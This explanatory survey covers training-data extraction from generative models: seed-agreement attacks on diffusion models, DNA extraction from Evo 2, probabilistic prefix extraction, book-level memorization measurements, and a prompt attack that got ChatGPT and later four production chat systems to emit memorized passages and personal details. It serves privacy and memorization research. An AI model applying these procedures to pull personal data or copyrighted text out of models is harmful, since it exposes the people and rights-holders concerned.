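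Counting near-identical pictures across seeds serves roughly the same purpose as measuring perplexity, because it estimates how probable a picture is. If m of the 500 pictures are near-identical, the model produces that picture from the caption with a probability of about m/500. A minimum of 10 therefore corresponds to about 2%, and the attack will usually miss a memorized picture that appears less often.

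Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, suggest that a memorized caption produces the same image from different seeds because the text influences the result much more than the starting noise does. With ordinary captions, the final image stays close to its starting noise, so different captions with the same seed often give similar layouts and colours.

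They also measured how well agreement between pictures identifies memorized prompts, using 500 captions known to produce copies and 2,000 other prompts. With 16 pictures per prompt, the tile-based pixel distance gave an AUC of 0.68. The AUC is the chance that a random memorized prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. Replacing the pixel distance with SSCD raised the AUC to 0.93. Doubling the number of pictures made little difference to either result.

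Part of the gap arises because the test set included template copies, which the tile distance tends to miss. The results are also based on far fewer images per caption than the original 500.

Even the SSCD version caught only 52% of the memorized prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. On 350,000 captions, that rate would produce about 3,500 false positives, far more than the number of copies the Stable Diffusion attack found. A large search therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which will miss many copies.

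Agreement among outputs may also be weaker evidence of memorization in newer models. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that recent text-to-image models, including SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, produce surprisingly little variety from a single prompt. If a model's images for any given caption look alike, their similarity is less useful for identifying memorized ones. A threshold chosen for Stable Diffusion 1.4 would therefore need recalibrating. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) argues that memorization tests in general need calibrating against images that the model has not memorized.

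### What the image attack found

The researchers sorted the flagged pictures by how similar the images in each clique were, then compared them with the training images. They counted 94 extracted images using a distance limit of 0.15, and 109 when they judged the top 1,000 by eye.

By ranking its candidates, the attack could identify 50 memorized images with no false positives. It could recover all of the memorized images it found with a precision above 50%, meaning that more than half of the images it flagged were real copies. These figures don't measure what share of all memorized images the attack found, which is unknown.

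Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use. Nearly all of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, as expected, because the search began with the most duplicated images.

Nasr and colleagues also attacked Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Stable Diffusion. They used the captions of its 1,000 most duplicated training images, again generating 500 images per caption, and identified 23 memorized images. That is 2.3% of the captions, compared with about 0.03% for Stable Diffusion. They treat this as clear evidence that Imagen memorizes more, but the comparison is uneven because the Stable Diffusion search went much further down its list, to images with fewer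 duplicates. This would lower its success rate even if the two models memorized equally.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for outliers, images whose CLIP embeddings were unusually far from those of their 1,000 nearest neighbours. They tried to extract the 500 most extreme outliers from Imagen and succeeded with 3, each of which occurred only once in the training data. They tried 10,000 on Stable Diffusion and extracted none. They attribute the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller training set.

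The 3 images extracted from Imagen matter for privacy because they show that a diffusion model can memorize an image that appears only once in its training data. GPT-2 similarly memorized strings that appeared in only one document.

### CIFAR-10 and the comparison with GANs

The same paper reports many more copied training images from small models. The researchers trained 16 diffusion models that take no captions, each on a random half of the 50,000 tiny pictures in CIFAR-10. Each model generated 65,536 pictures, about a million in total. Among these, the researchers found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the collection.

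The researchers found these copies by comparing every output directly with the training set, which an attacker wouldn't have. They describe this as a check that the models memorize, not as an attack. The paper's abstract reports over a thousand extracted images, a total that is only possible if these copies are counted. The 2.5% figure combines results from 16 models trained on different halves of the data, so it isn't the rate for a single model.

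They used the same procedure to compare diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns noise into a picture in one pass, and the discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generator never receives training pictures and learns about them only through the discriminator. A diffusion model, by contrast, is trained to restore the training pictures themselves.

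The researchers took models already trained on all of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million images from each. Five GANs yielded between 49 and 150 training images, and two diffusion models yielded 232 and 301. Image quality does not explain the gap, because the best GAN and the better diffusion model had the same score on FID, a standard measure of quality, yet the diffusion model yielded twice as many training images.

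The paper also concludes that better models tend to memorize more. That is true at the extremes, but the pattern among the GANs is uneven, since the second-best GAN yielded only 57 images and one with much worse quality yielded 95. These results come from tiny images generated without captions, so they may not carry over to large commercial systems.

Different kinds of model also memorized many of the same images. A GAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 had memorized 361 images, and 244 of these were among the 1,280 from the diffusion models. If each kind of model had memorized images at random, the expected overlap would have been about 10. Some images are evidently easier to memorize than others, regardless of how the model generates images.

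### The same design on DNA

In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this design to attack Evo 2 7B, a model that generates DNA one base at a time. The model is autoregressive, like GPT-2, but their attacker sees only the generated sequences and no probabilities, so they looked for agreement between outputs, as in the Stable Diffusion attack.

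The researchers gave the model prefixes of 300 or 500 bases from viruses that infect bacteria, or from plasmids, which are small loops of DNA found mostly in bacteria. For each prefix, they generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 bases. They used a program to align each pair of continuations, because insertions and deletions are common in DNA and would make a position-by-position comparison fail. They counted a pair as a match if a single alignment covered at least 70% of both continuations and the bases in it were at least 99% identical. They kept groups of at least 8 continuations in which every pair matched.

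They found 888 such groups across 304 runs with a target of about 2.7 million continuations. Of these groups, 85 (9.6%) contained a stretch of at least 500 bases that matched the training data with at least 99% identity. The longest match covered all 5,000 bases.

Agreement was a much weaker signal here than on Stable Diffusion. Even when all 30 continuations agreed, only 16% of the groups matched. DNA contains many repetitive stretches, and outputs can agree on these without memorization. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.35, which makes outputs more alike in general.

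The success rate may also be an underestimate. The researchers split part of the training data in two, took prefixes from one half and searched for matches only in the other. A continuation that correctly completed the record its prefix came from would not count unless the other half contained something very similar.

Related organisms cause the opposite problem, since they share long stretches of nearly identical DNA. After filtering out repetitive sequences and matches to more than one record, Mao and colleagues had 22 extractions left. They then removed any with a close relative in the attacker's own half of the data. This left 11 extractions when the limit was 99% identity and only 4 when it was 98%, and those 4 came from just two places in the training data. This is some evidence, but not much, that the attack can extract DNA when the attacker has nothing similar.

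Perplexity also failed in this experiment, in much the same way as on GPT-2. The researchers picked the continuation with the lowest perplexity from each of 27 runs with greedy decoding. None of the 27 matched the training data, and 26 were too repetitive to pass the filters. The continuations that did match had a higher median perplexity than the rest, 1.079 against 1.008. The researchers did not try dividing by a second measure, as Carlini and colleagues did with zlib, so the experiment shows only that perplexity alone is a poor guide.

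The choice between filtering by perplexity and filtering by agreement among outputs seems to depend mainly on what the attacker can see. An attacker who sees only a language model's finished text can count repeated outputs, as with images from a diffusion model.

### What the attacks cost and what the attacker must know

The table compares the main experiments. The CIFAR-10 row is a measurement and not an attack.

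| Model | What the search started from | Signal | Outputs | Copies confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nothing, or 5–10 tokens from web pages | Perplexity and ratios | 600,000 | 604 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images | Agreement between seeds | 175 million | 94 (109 by eye) |
| Imagen | Captions of the 1,000 most duplicated images | Agreement between seeds | 500,000 | 23 |
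| CIFAR-10 models | The whole training set | Direct comparison | About 1 million | 1,280 |
| Evo 2 7B | DNA of the same kinds as the target | Agreement between continuations | About 2.7 million | 22 |

GPT-2 produced one confirmed copy per 1,000 outputs, and Stable Diffusion one per 1.9 million. These rates depend on how each attack was run, so the nearly 2,000-fold gap doesn't measure how much more GPT-2 leaks. The image attack needed 500 outputs per caption to detect memorization, and nearly all the captions yielded no confirmed copies. The researchers would also have confirmed more copies from GPT-2 if they had checked more candidates.

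Generating pictures and DNA in these quantities takes substantial computing time. In tests by Wen and colleagues, one workstation graphics card took about 2.5 seconds to generate a picture. At that speed, 175 million pictures would take about 120,000 hours, though the faster sampler would cut this to perhaps a tenth. An A100, a data-centre chip, took 100 to 110 seconds to generate a single DNA continuation, so generating 2.7 million one at a time would take about 80,000 hours. For GPT-2, the main constraint was human labour, because the researchers had to look up each of the 1,800 candidates by hand.

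The attacks also differ in what the attacker must know beforehand. The GPT-2 attacker needs no training data but does need the model's probabilities. The Stable Diffusion attacker can work with finished pictures but has to know which captions to try. The researchers found those captions by searching the public training set for duplicates. Imagen's training set is private, so an outsider could not have chosen prompts this way. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) shows that captions are not always necessary. It describes recovering training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without prompts, by repeatedly adding noise to a picture and removing it.

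Later work has also reduced the computation needed for the search. Webster estimates that his attack on Stable Diffusion needs about 2,000 times fewer runs of the network per caption, and he found a similar number of exact copies. Some of the captions he identified on Stable Diffusion 1 also produced copies from Midjourney v4, a closed system whose training data is unknown. An attacker could therefore run the search on an open model and then try the successful captions on a closed one.

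## Completing a known passage: prefix extraction from language models

Generate-and-filter attacks look for any memorized text. Discoverable extraction instead tests whether the model can complete a specific passage from its training data when prompted with the beginning. Usually the prompt (the prefix) and the text that follows it (the suffix) are 50 tokens each, and the passage counts as extracted if greedy decoding produces the suffix exactly.

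Prefix extraction requires the training text, so it is more a way to measure memorization than a realistic attack. Nasr and colleagues used the open model GPT-Neo 6B to compare it with sampling from short, unrelated prompts, which an attacker can do without the training data. In one set of training sequences, the prefix test identified 5,010 as memorized. Several hundred billion tokens of sampled output contained 1,799 of these (36%), along with 618 others from the set that the prefix test had missed.

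Carlini and colleagues found that models complete more passages when the prefix is longer. An attacker doesn't always need the prefix in its original language. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web text leading up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle and translated it into four other languages. The models still produced some of the correct contact details. Success fell sharply when a paraphrase lost the original wording, even in English.

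### Why one greedy attempt is not enough

Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model has clearly memorized. In the Pythia 12B example from Hayes and colleagues, it chose one wrong token. Every later token of the true suffix ranked first, so correcting that choice would have recovered the whole passage. The true suffix was also more probable overall than the text that greedy decoding produced. A test based on greedy decoding still counts this passage as not extracted, just as it would a passage the model has never seen.

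Hayes and colleagues propose measuring the probability of the suffix instead, an approach called probabilistic extraction. The probability of producing the suffix in one attempt, written p_z, is the product of its token probabilities after the decoding rule has adjusted them. Top-k decoding with k = 40, for instance, sets the probability of every token outside the 40 most probable to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Calculating p_z takes about as much computation as the greedy test.

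It is then easy to work out how many attempts an attacker would need. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p_z. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. To have a chance of at least p of succeeding once, the attacker needs

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p_z) ≤ log(1 − p). Since log(1 − p_z) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

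n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

The table applies this to a 50-token suffix, with the same probability for every token and a target of p = 95%.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole suffix | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 580 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 210,000 |

Small differences in per-token probability compound over 50 tokens. If a model gives each token of a passage a probability of 0.99, sampling produces the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.80 per token, that falls to about once in 70,000 attempts, which is too rare for most attackers to extract the passage.

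The average number of attempts until the first success is 1/p_z. A suffix with a probability of 0.1% therefore takes 1,000 attempts on average, but a 95% chance of producing it at least once requires about 3,000. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates matched the predictions. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that generate text by denoising.

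The formula gives the number of attempts needed to produce the right text, but the attacker also has to recognize it. Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can often check a phone number or credit card number by other means. Someone trying to recover an unknown page of a novel has no such check and would be left with hundreds of plausible versions.

### How much the greedy test misses

Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, a public collection of a failed energy company's correspondence that was in the models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the examples from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. Top-k decoding, with any number of attempts, extracted at most 9.04% from the 2.8B model and 16.07% from the 12B model.

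These maximums include suffixes that might take a huge number of attempts to extract, so they are upper bounds rather than estimates of what an attacker would get. But the greedy test misses a lot even at realistic numbers of attempts. If a 10% chance of success is enough to count an email as extractable, the extraction rate exceeds the greedy rate after only a few attempts. The 10% threshold is sensible for private information because even one leak does harm.

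The greedy test can also misrank models. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size with the same training data, but probabilistic extraction extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

The greedy rate can also overstate what ordinary users would see. Greedy decoding produces the same text every time, even if that text has only a 5% chance of appearing under random decoding, which many deployed systems use. For Pythia 2.8B, it took about 17 random attempts per email before the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of appearing at least once matched the greedy rate. A provider that limits repeated requests could therefore keep extraction below the greedy rate.

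### Measuring memorization across whole books

Most prefix tests use random passages from the training data and report an average, which gives little information about any particular work. Cooper and colleagues measured memorization book by book in 14 open-weight models. They chose 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several companies used for training. Half were a random sample, and the rest included popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who had sued Meta.

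The program slides a 100-token window over each book. It uses the first 50 tokens as the prefix, computes the probability of the other 50, then moves forward 10 characters and repeats. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, which gives roughly 27,000 overlapping tests. The overlap matters because nobody outside the company knows where the training program cut the book into pieces, and a passage may be much easier to extract from one starting point than from another.

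A suffix counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, a threshold that the researchers checked on books the models had not been trained on. They then computed what they call extraction coverage:

coverage(τ) = characters inside at least one suffix with p_z ≥ τ / characters in the book

Raising τ limits the count to text that is easier to extract. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

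| Model | Book | p_z at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

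All three models had both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* in their training data. Llama 3.1 70B could complete passages covering 43% of *Harry Potter* in an average of two attempts or fewer, but almost none of *Sandman Slim*. At the 0.1% threshold, its coverage of *Harry Potter* was about 96%, and it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, but it could complete only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3.

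Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% even in the largest Llama models. The heavily memorized books were often popular. Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B covered 4% and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 6%. Newer versions of Llama generally memorized more than older ones of the same size.

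Coverage also depends on prefix length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. But some long sections of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any prefix length up to 800 tokens.

Coverage is a fairly generous measure. A 50-token suffix is about 200 characters long, so each character falls inside roughly 20 of the overlapping suffixes, and one successful extraction is enough to count the character as covered. High coverage also doesn't mean that someone without the book could extract it this way, because the tester supplies the book's actual text for every prefix and would need at least half the book to extract the other half.

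### Regenerating a book from its first words

Cooper and colleagues then tried to recover all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, supplying only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They had the model generate 50 tokens at a time and added each new passage to the prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, they dropped the oldest text to make room, so from then on the prompt contained only text that the model had written.

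Decoding used beam search, which kept the eight most promising continuations at each step instead of one. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter heading and continued generating text.

The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Most differences were in spacing, capital letters or the marking of italics, and occasionally the model skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search involves no randomness, so the same settings produce the same text every time.

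The researchers picked this book and model because the sliding window had shown extremely high probabilities throughout, and they call the result an extreme case. The result still shows that separate memorized passages can join into a continuous text, which the sliding window alone could not establish.

### Counting near-copies

All these probabilities are for exact suffixes. A model may have little chance of producing a passage exactly but a good chance of producing it with a different dash or one extra space. Cooper and colleagues define the near-verbatim probability as the total for all acceptable versions:

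p_near = Σ Pr(v | prefix), summed over every continuation v within five edits of the true suffix

Adding these up directly is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix, and insertions and deletions add many more.

The obvious alternative, generating many continuations and counting the near-copies, is slow. If near-copies have a total probability of 1%, the attempts formula shows that it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes around 100,000 samples for each passage.

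The researchers instead adapted beam search to find the most probable continuations directly:

1. Start from the prefix, with an empty continuation.
2. Extend each continuation by each of the 40 most probable next tokens, and multiply its probability by that token's probability under top-k decoding.
3. Keep the 20 most probable continuations and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last token, then keep all of the up to 800 candidates.
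5. Add up the probabilities of the candidates within five edits of the true suffix.

The sum is a guaranteed lower bound because each candidate's probability is exact and the only possible error is missing some near-copies. Calculating it takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. A refined version reduces the work further by dropping any continuation that can no longer finish within five edits.

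The search can ignore nearly all possible continuations because a memorized suffix has to stay close to the model's top choices. A token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most 50%, and ten such tokens would put a suffix below the 0.1% threshold, so a memorized suffix can contain at most nine. Similarly, it can contain at most two tokens from outside the top ten. A suffix within these limits is likely to be kept in each round of discarding, though this is not guaranteed.

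Llama 1 13B has a 14.3% chance of producing the "careless people" sentence from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but at least a 71.6% chance of producing it within five edits. A test that counts only exact matches therefore misses about four fifths of the risk for this sentence.

The method also finds passages that exact tests miss. Llama 2 70B had 4,324 extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby*, and 1,606 of these passed the 0.1% threshold only when near-copies counted. For most of the 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens fell outside the model's top 40. The near-copies of these passages had an average probability of 8.6%. One near-copy differed from the original only by a space after a dash, and the model had a 78% chance of producing a near-copy of that passage.

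The gain from counting near-copies depends on both the text and the model. In larger Llama 2 models, the exact text made up a smaller share of the total probability for *Gatsby* passages, perhaps because the models had trained on several editions. For Pythia models and the Enron emails, this share rose sharply with model size.

A suffix with a probability of 0.1% takes 1,000 attempts on average to produce if the model draws tokens at random. But Cooper and colleagues report that beam search can often produce a near-copy of such a suffix in a single attempt, because it searches for probable text. The number of attempts therefore depends on both the model and the decoding rule, and an attacker who can choose the rule may need far fewer.

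### Chat systems

Prefix tests work on base models, which continue whatever text they receive. Most people instead use chat systems, which developers have trained further to answer questions and hold a conversation. These systems start each reply as a new turn, so a user can't make the model continue directly from a passage. Users usually can't see token probabilities or choose beam search either, which rules out the calculations above.

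This further training appears to make prefix extraction much less effective. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to repeat short random pieces of text and continue them. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to copied passages of 50 tokens or more. The figure was about 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that still accepted ordinary text to continue.

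The researchers then found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT depart from its conversational style and produce memorized text about 150 times as often as before. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included verbatim paragraphs from novels and the personal details of dozens of people.

OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers compared the output with 9 terabytes of text from public training sets. This check can only undercount copied text, because some of it may not be in those sets. The prompts contained none of the recovered text, so it must have come from the model.

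So the chat training had hidden the memorized text without removing it. The attack was specific to that model, and the researchers told OpenAI about it before publishing. A later version of the study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The study still matters for testing because a low rate of copying in normal use can't establish that a chat model has memorized little.

### Books from four production models

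The 2023 attack extracted passages without targeting particular texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover specific books from four commercial systems: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and GPT-4.1. They ran the tests in August and September 2025. All four companies have since released newer models, so the results can't show how today's systems behave.

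The procedure had two stages. The researchers first gave the system part of a book's opening, typically from the first sentence or two, and asked for an exact continuation. They went on to the second stage only if the reply reproduced at least 60% of the rest of that opening in one unbroken run of words. They then kept asking the system to continue, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more text from the book. Some of the systems refused at first.

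The researchers needed a new way to count copied text, because the outputs were tens of thousands of words long and wandered in and out of the original. Their program works in these steps:

1. Find runs of identical words that appear in the same order in the book and the output.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, and discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join what remains across gaps of up to ten words, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.
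4. Divide the number of matching words left by the number of words in the book.

The 100-word minimum is well above the roughly 37 words in the usual 50-token test. The program leaves out the words in the gaps and counts a repeated passage only once. It also misses passages that come out in the wrong order, so the true amount of copying may be higher.

The researchers tried thirteen books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized. The table gives the share recovered for six of them, calculated from the paper's word counts.

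| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | not run |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for *Harry Potter*: 95.8%, 76.8%, 70.3% and 4.0%. By either set of figures, three of the four systems reproduced most of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly complete copies of four books, two of which are still under copyright in the United States. Most other runs recovered less than 10%.

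A small percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. The 3.9% of *Harry Potter* that GPT-4.1 produced is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is about 3,700. The longest near-copied stretch was 9,070 words of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the systems, because they adjusted the settings separately for each one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing only two parameters that discourage repetition greatly affected how much of *Harry Potter* was extracted. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its low figures reflect where it stopped rather than how much it had memorized. More intensive runs that started from the opening of each chapter recovered more.

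As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models got past the first stage with it. The same was true of *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen older books.

Much of the remaining output retold the books in new words. GPT-4.1, for instance, wrote its own version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, with the same characters and events. The researchers did not count these retellings as extraction or measure how common they were.

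Cost is the main practical limit. Recovering *Harry Potter* cost about $120 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $8 with Grok 3 and $2.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since there are easier ways to get a pirated copy of a famous novel, the results matter more as evidence of what the models have memorized. The same method might work on text that is harder to find elsewhere, but the study didn't test this.

### Why a long text can be rebuilt in pieces

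A model can reproduce a whole book, which may seem surprising because an exact copy becomes less likely as the text gets longer. Suppose a model gives every token of a 100,000-token book a probability of 99.9%. It then has a 95% chance of reproducing any given 50-token passage exactly, but less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of reproducing the whole book exactly in one random run.

Dividing the book into passages doesn't change that calculation by itself, because the probabilities still multiply. It helps to avoid random draws: the experiment with Llama used beam search, and Ahmed and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so both kept to highly probable text. It also helps that neither study required a perfect copy. A prompt with a wrong comma still closely resembles the book, so the model usually continues with the right words.

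An attacker who can recognize a bad passage can also save attempts by retrying only that passage. If each of ten passages has a 50% chance of being right, getting all ten right in a single run takes an average of 1,024 runs, while retrying each passage until it is right takes an average of 20 passage attempts in total.

Each output serves as the next prompt, so a serious error can also spread. Many runs on commercial systems began with accurate text from the first chapter and then drifted from the book. After that, the prompt contained more and more text that was not in the original, and less that could lead the model back to it.

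Ordinary generation with a diffusion model offers no such sequence of prompts. Each step also starts from the result of the one before, but that result is a noisy version of the whole image, and no part is finished before the rest. A new seed normally changes the whole image. Working on one part at a time requires inpainting, which holds some of the image fixed while the model fills in the rest. An attacker who has part of a training image can use inpainting to try to recover the missing part, and could also keep the good parts of one output while regenerating the others.

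## Steering an image model towards a memorized picture

Inpainting is the closest image counterpart to prefix extraction, but it requires part of the training picture. Attackers rarely have that, so most methods steer the model with something else, such as a caption, a prompt found by search, or the difference between two versions of a model.

### Filling in a hidden half

During inpainting, the program replaces the visible region at every denoising step with the true pixels, adding noise to match that step. The model therefore has to generate a hidden region that fits the visible one. Nasr and colleagues used inpainting to attack their CIFAR-10 models, which take no captions. They hid the left half of each of 100 pictures and had a model fill it in 5,000 times, each time with different noise.

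The attacker then has to pick the best of 5,000 candidates without seeing the original. The researchers ranked them by

score = loss of the completed picture under the attacked model / its loss under a model that never trained on the original

with both losses measured at timestep 100. A low score means that the attacked model finds the picture unusually easy to denoise. Carlini and colleagues used the same idea on GPT-2 when they compared its perplexity with that of a smaller model.

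A model can often guess the left half of a car from the right half, so a good completion doesn't prove memorization. Nasr and colleagues therefore ran the attack on models that had trained on the picture and on models that hadn't. In each case they measured the average distance between the ten best-ranked completions and the original. The completions were substantially closer when the model had trained on the picture.

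They also examined one picture of a bird, hiding the central 60% of its pixels. When completions were ranked by the attacked model's loss alone, the top ones still differed noticeably from the original. Dividing by the second model's loss removed completions with low loss under both models, and the top-ranked ones then looked more like the bird. The division made little difference for a model that had not trained on the bird, so the ranking seems to depend on memorization.

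This attacker needs part of the picture, the model's weights, and a second model trained on similar data without the picture. The experiment covers only tiny images. Its result is a difference in average distance rather than a number of recovered pictures, so it can't be compared with the extraction rates from prefix tests on text.

### A caption instead of a prefix

A caption contains none of the picture's pixels, so a match with a training photograph can't have come from the prompt. But a caption only describes the picture, so it gives the attacker less control than a text prefix, which an attacker can lengthen if they have more of the passage.

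A caption can also lead the model to copy a training picture other than the one it belonged to. This happened with 37 of the copies in Webster's experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.

The main difficulty is knowing which captions to try. In the 2023 generate-and-filter attack, nearly all the computation went into captions that yielded nothing.

### One denoising step per caption

Webster found a test that takes much less computation. A memorized picture is often recognizable after a single denoising step, while other captions give only a blur at that point. This makes sense because the network has only noise and a caption to work from. Many pictures could fit an ordinary caption, so the best single guess is something like their average, whereas a memorized caption has only one likely picture.

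To measure this without looking at the pictures, he computed

score(c) = ‖σε − D(σε, c)‖²

Here ε is random noise, σ is the noise level at the start of generation, and D(σε, c) is the network's one-step estimate of the clean picture for caption c. The score measures how much the network changes the noise in that step, and a high score suggests memorization. Webster computed it for the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images in LAION-2B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Each caption took one run of the network.

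He calls this a white-box attack, although the attacker doesn't need to read the weights. The attacker only needs to know the starting noise and see the result of the first step. For Stable Diffusion, the attacker also needs the encoder that compresses pictures before denoising.

A second version works for an attacker who sees only pictures but can set the number of denoising steps to one. It generates a one-step picture g from each of J seeds, marks the edges in each, and counts the pixels where the edges agree:

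score(c) = number of pixels where (1/J) × Σ Edge(gⱼ) ≥ γ

The threshold γ sets how many of the pictures must have an edge in the same place. Blurry pictures have few edges, and those edges fall in different places for different seeds. Even with only four seeds, the test was too slow to run on millions of captions, so Webster applied it only to the 30,000 that scored highest on the first test. The second test was therefore not a true black-box attack on Stable Diffusion 1.

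The edge test was much less precise than the first test. Some of its highest-ranked captions produced textures or nearly empty backgrounds, which can look alike without being copies. Precision was much higher when Webster generated 500 full pictures for each top-ranked caption and checked whether they matched, as in the 2023 attack. The one-step test is therefore most useful for shortening the list of captions before a slower check.

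He then tried the captions on other models. The table gives the number of copies he confirmed.

| Model | Exact copies | Template copies | Copies of another caption's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Realistic Vision | 90 | 32 | 15 |
| OpenJourney | 73 | 29 | 14 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Realistic Vision and OpenJourney are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that other developers trained further on new pictures. The extra training did not remove the memorized pictures, and Realistic Vision produced more exact copies than the original. For Stable Diffusion 2, Webster writes that he found no exact copies, although his table lists four.

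The low counts for DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney are hard to interpret. Webster reused the 500 captions that scored highest on Stable Diffusion 1 instead of searching each model for its own. He tested only about 100 of them on Midjourney, entering them by hand and varying the number of steps until a copy appeared.

### Searching for prompts without the training data

These attacks take their captions from the training set, which became a problem when LAION went offline. Most companies never publish their training data. In *MemBench*, Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) searched without any training captions for prompts that trigger memorized pictures.

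Their search relies on a score from Wen and colleagues, which also needs only the first denoising step:

score(p) = average over seeds of ‖ prediction with prompt p − prediction without a prompt ‖

The score is the size of the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, and a high score suggests memorization. In Wen and colleagues' tests, it separated memorized from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96 using one seed and 0.99 using four. Using SSCD to compare 16 finished pictures gave an AUC of 0.93.

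Hong and colleagues look for prompts that make this score as high as possible:

1. Start with a sentence made entirely of blanks.
2. Pick one position at random and blank it out.
3. Ask BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, for the most likely words in that position.
4. Compute the score of the whole prompt with each of these words.
5. Choose one of the words at random, with a probability proportional to e^(score/K), and return to step 2.

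The constant K controls how strongly the search favours high scores. With K = 1, a word that scores 2 points higher than another is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. The search sometimes accepts a worse word, which helps it escape dead ends. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

For each prompt found this way, the researchers generated 100 pictures and looked for a cluster of at least 20 similar ones. They entered pictures from these clusters into a reverse image search engine, and a person checked the results. Finding a memorized picture took an average of 2.08 hours on one A100 chip.

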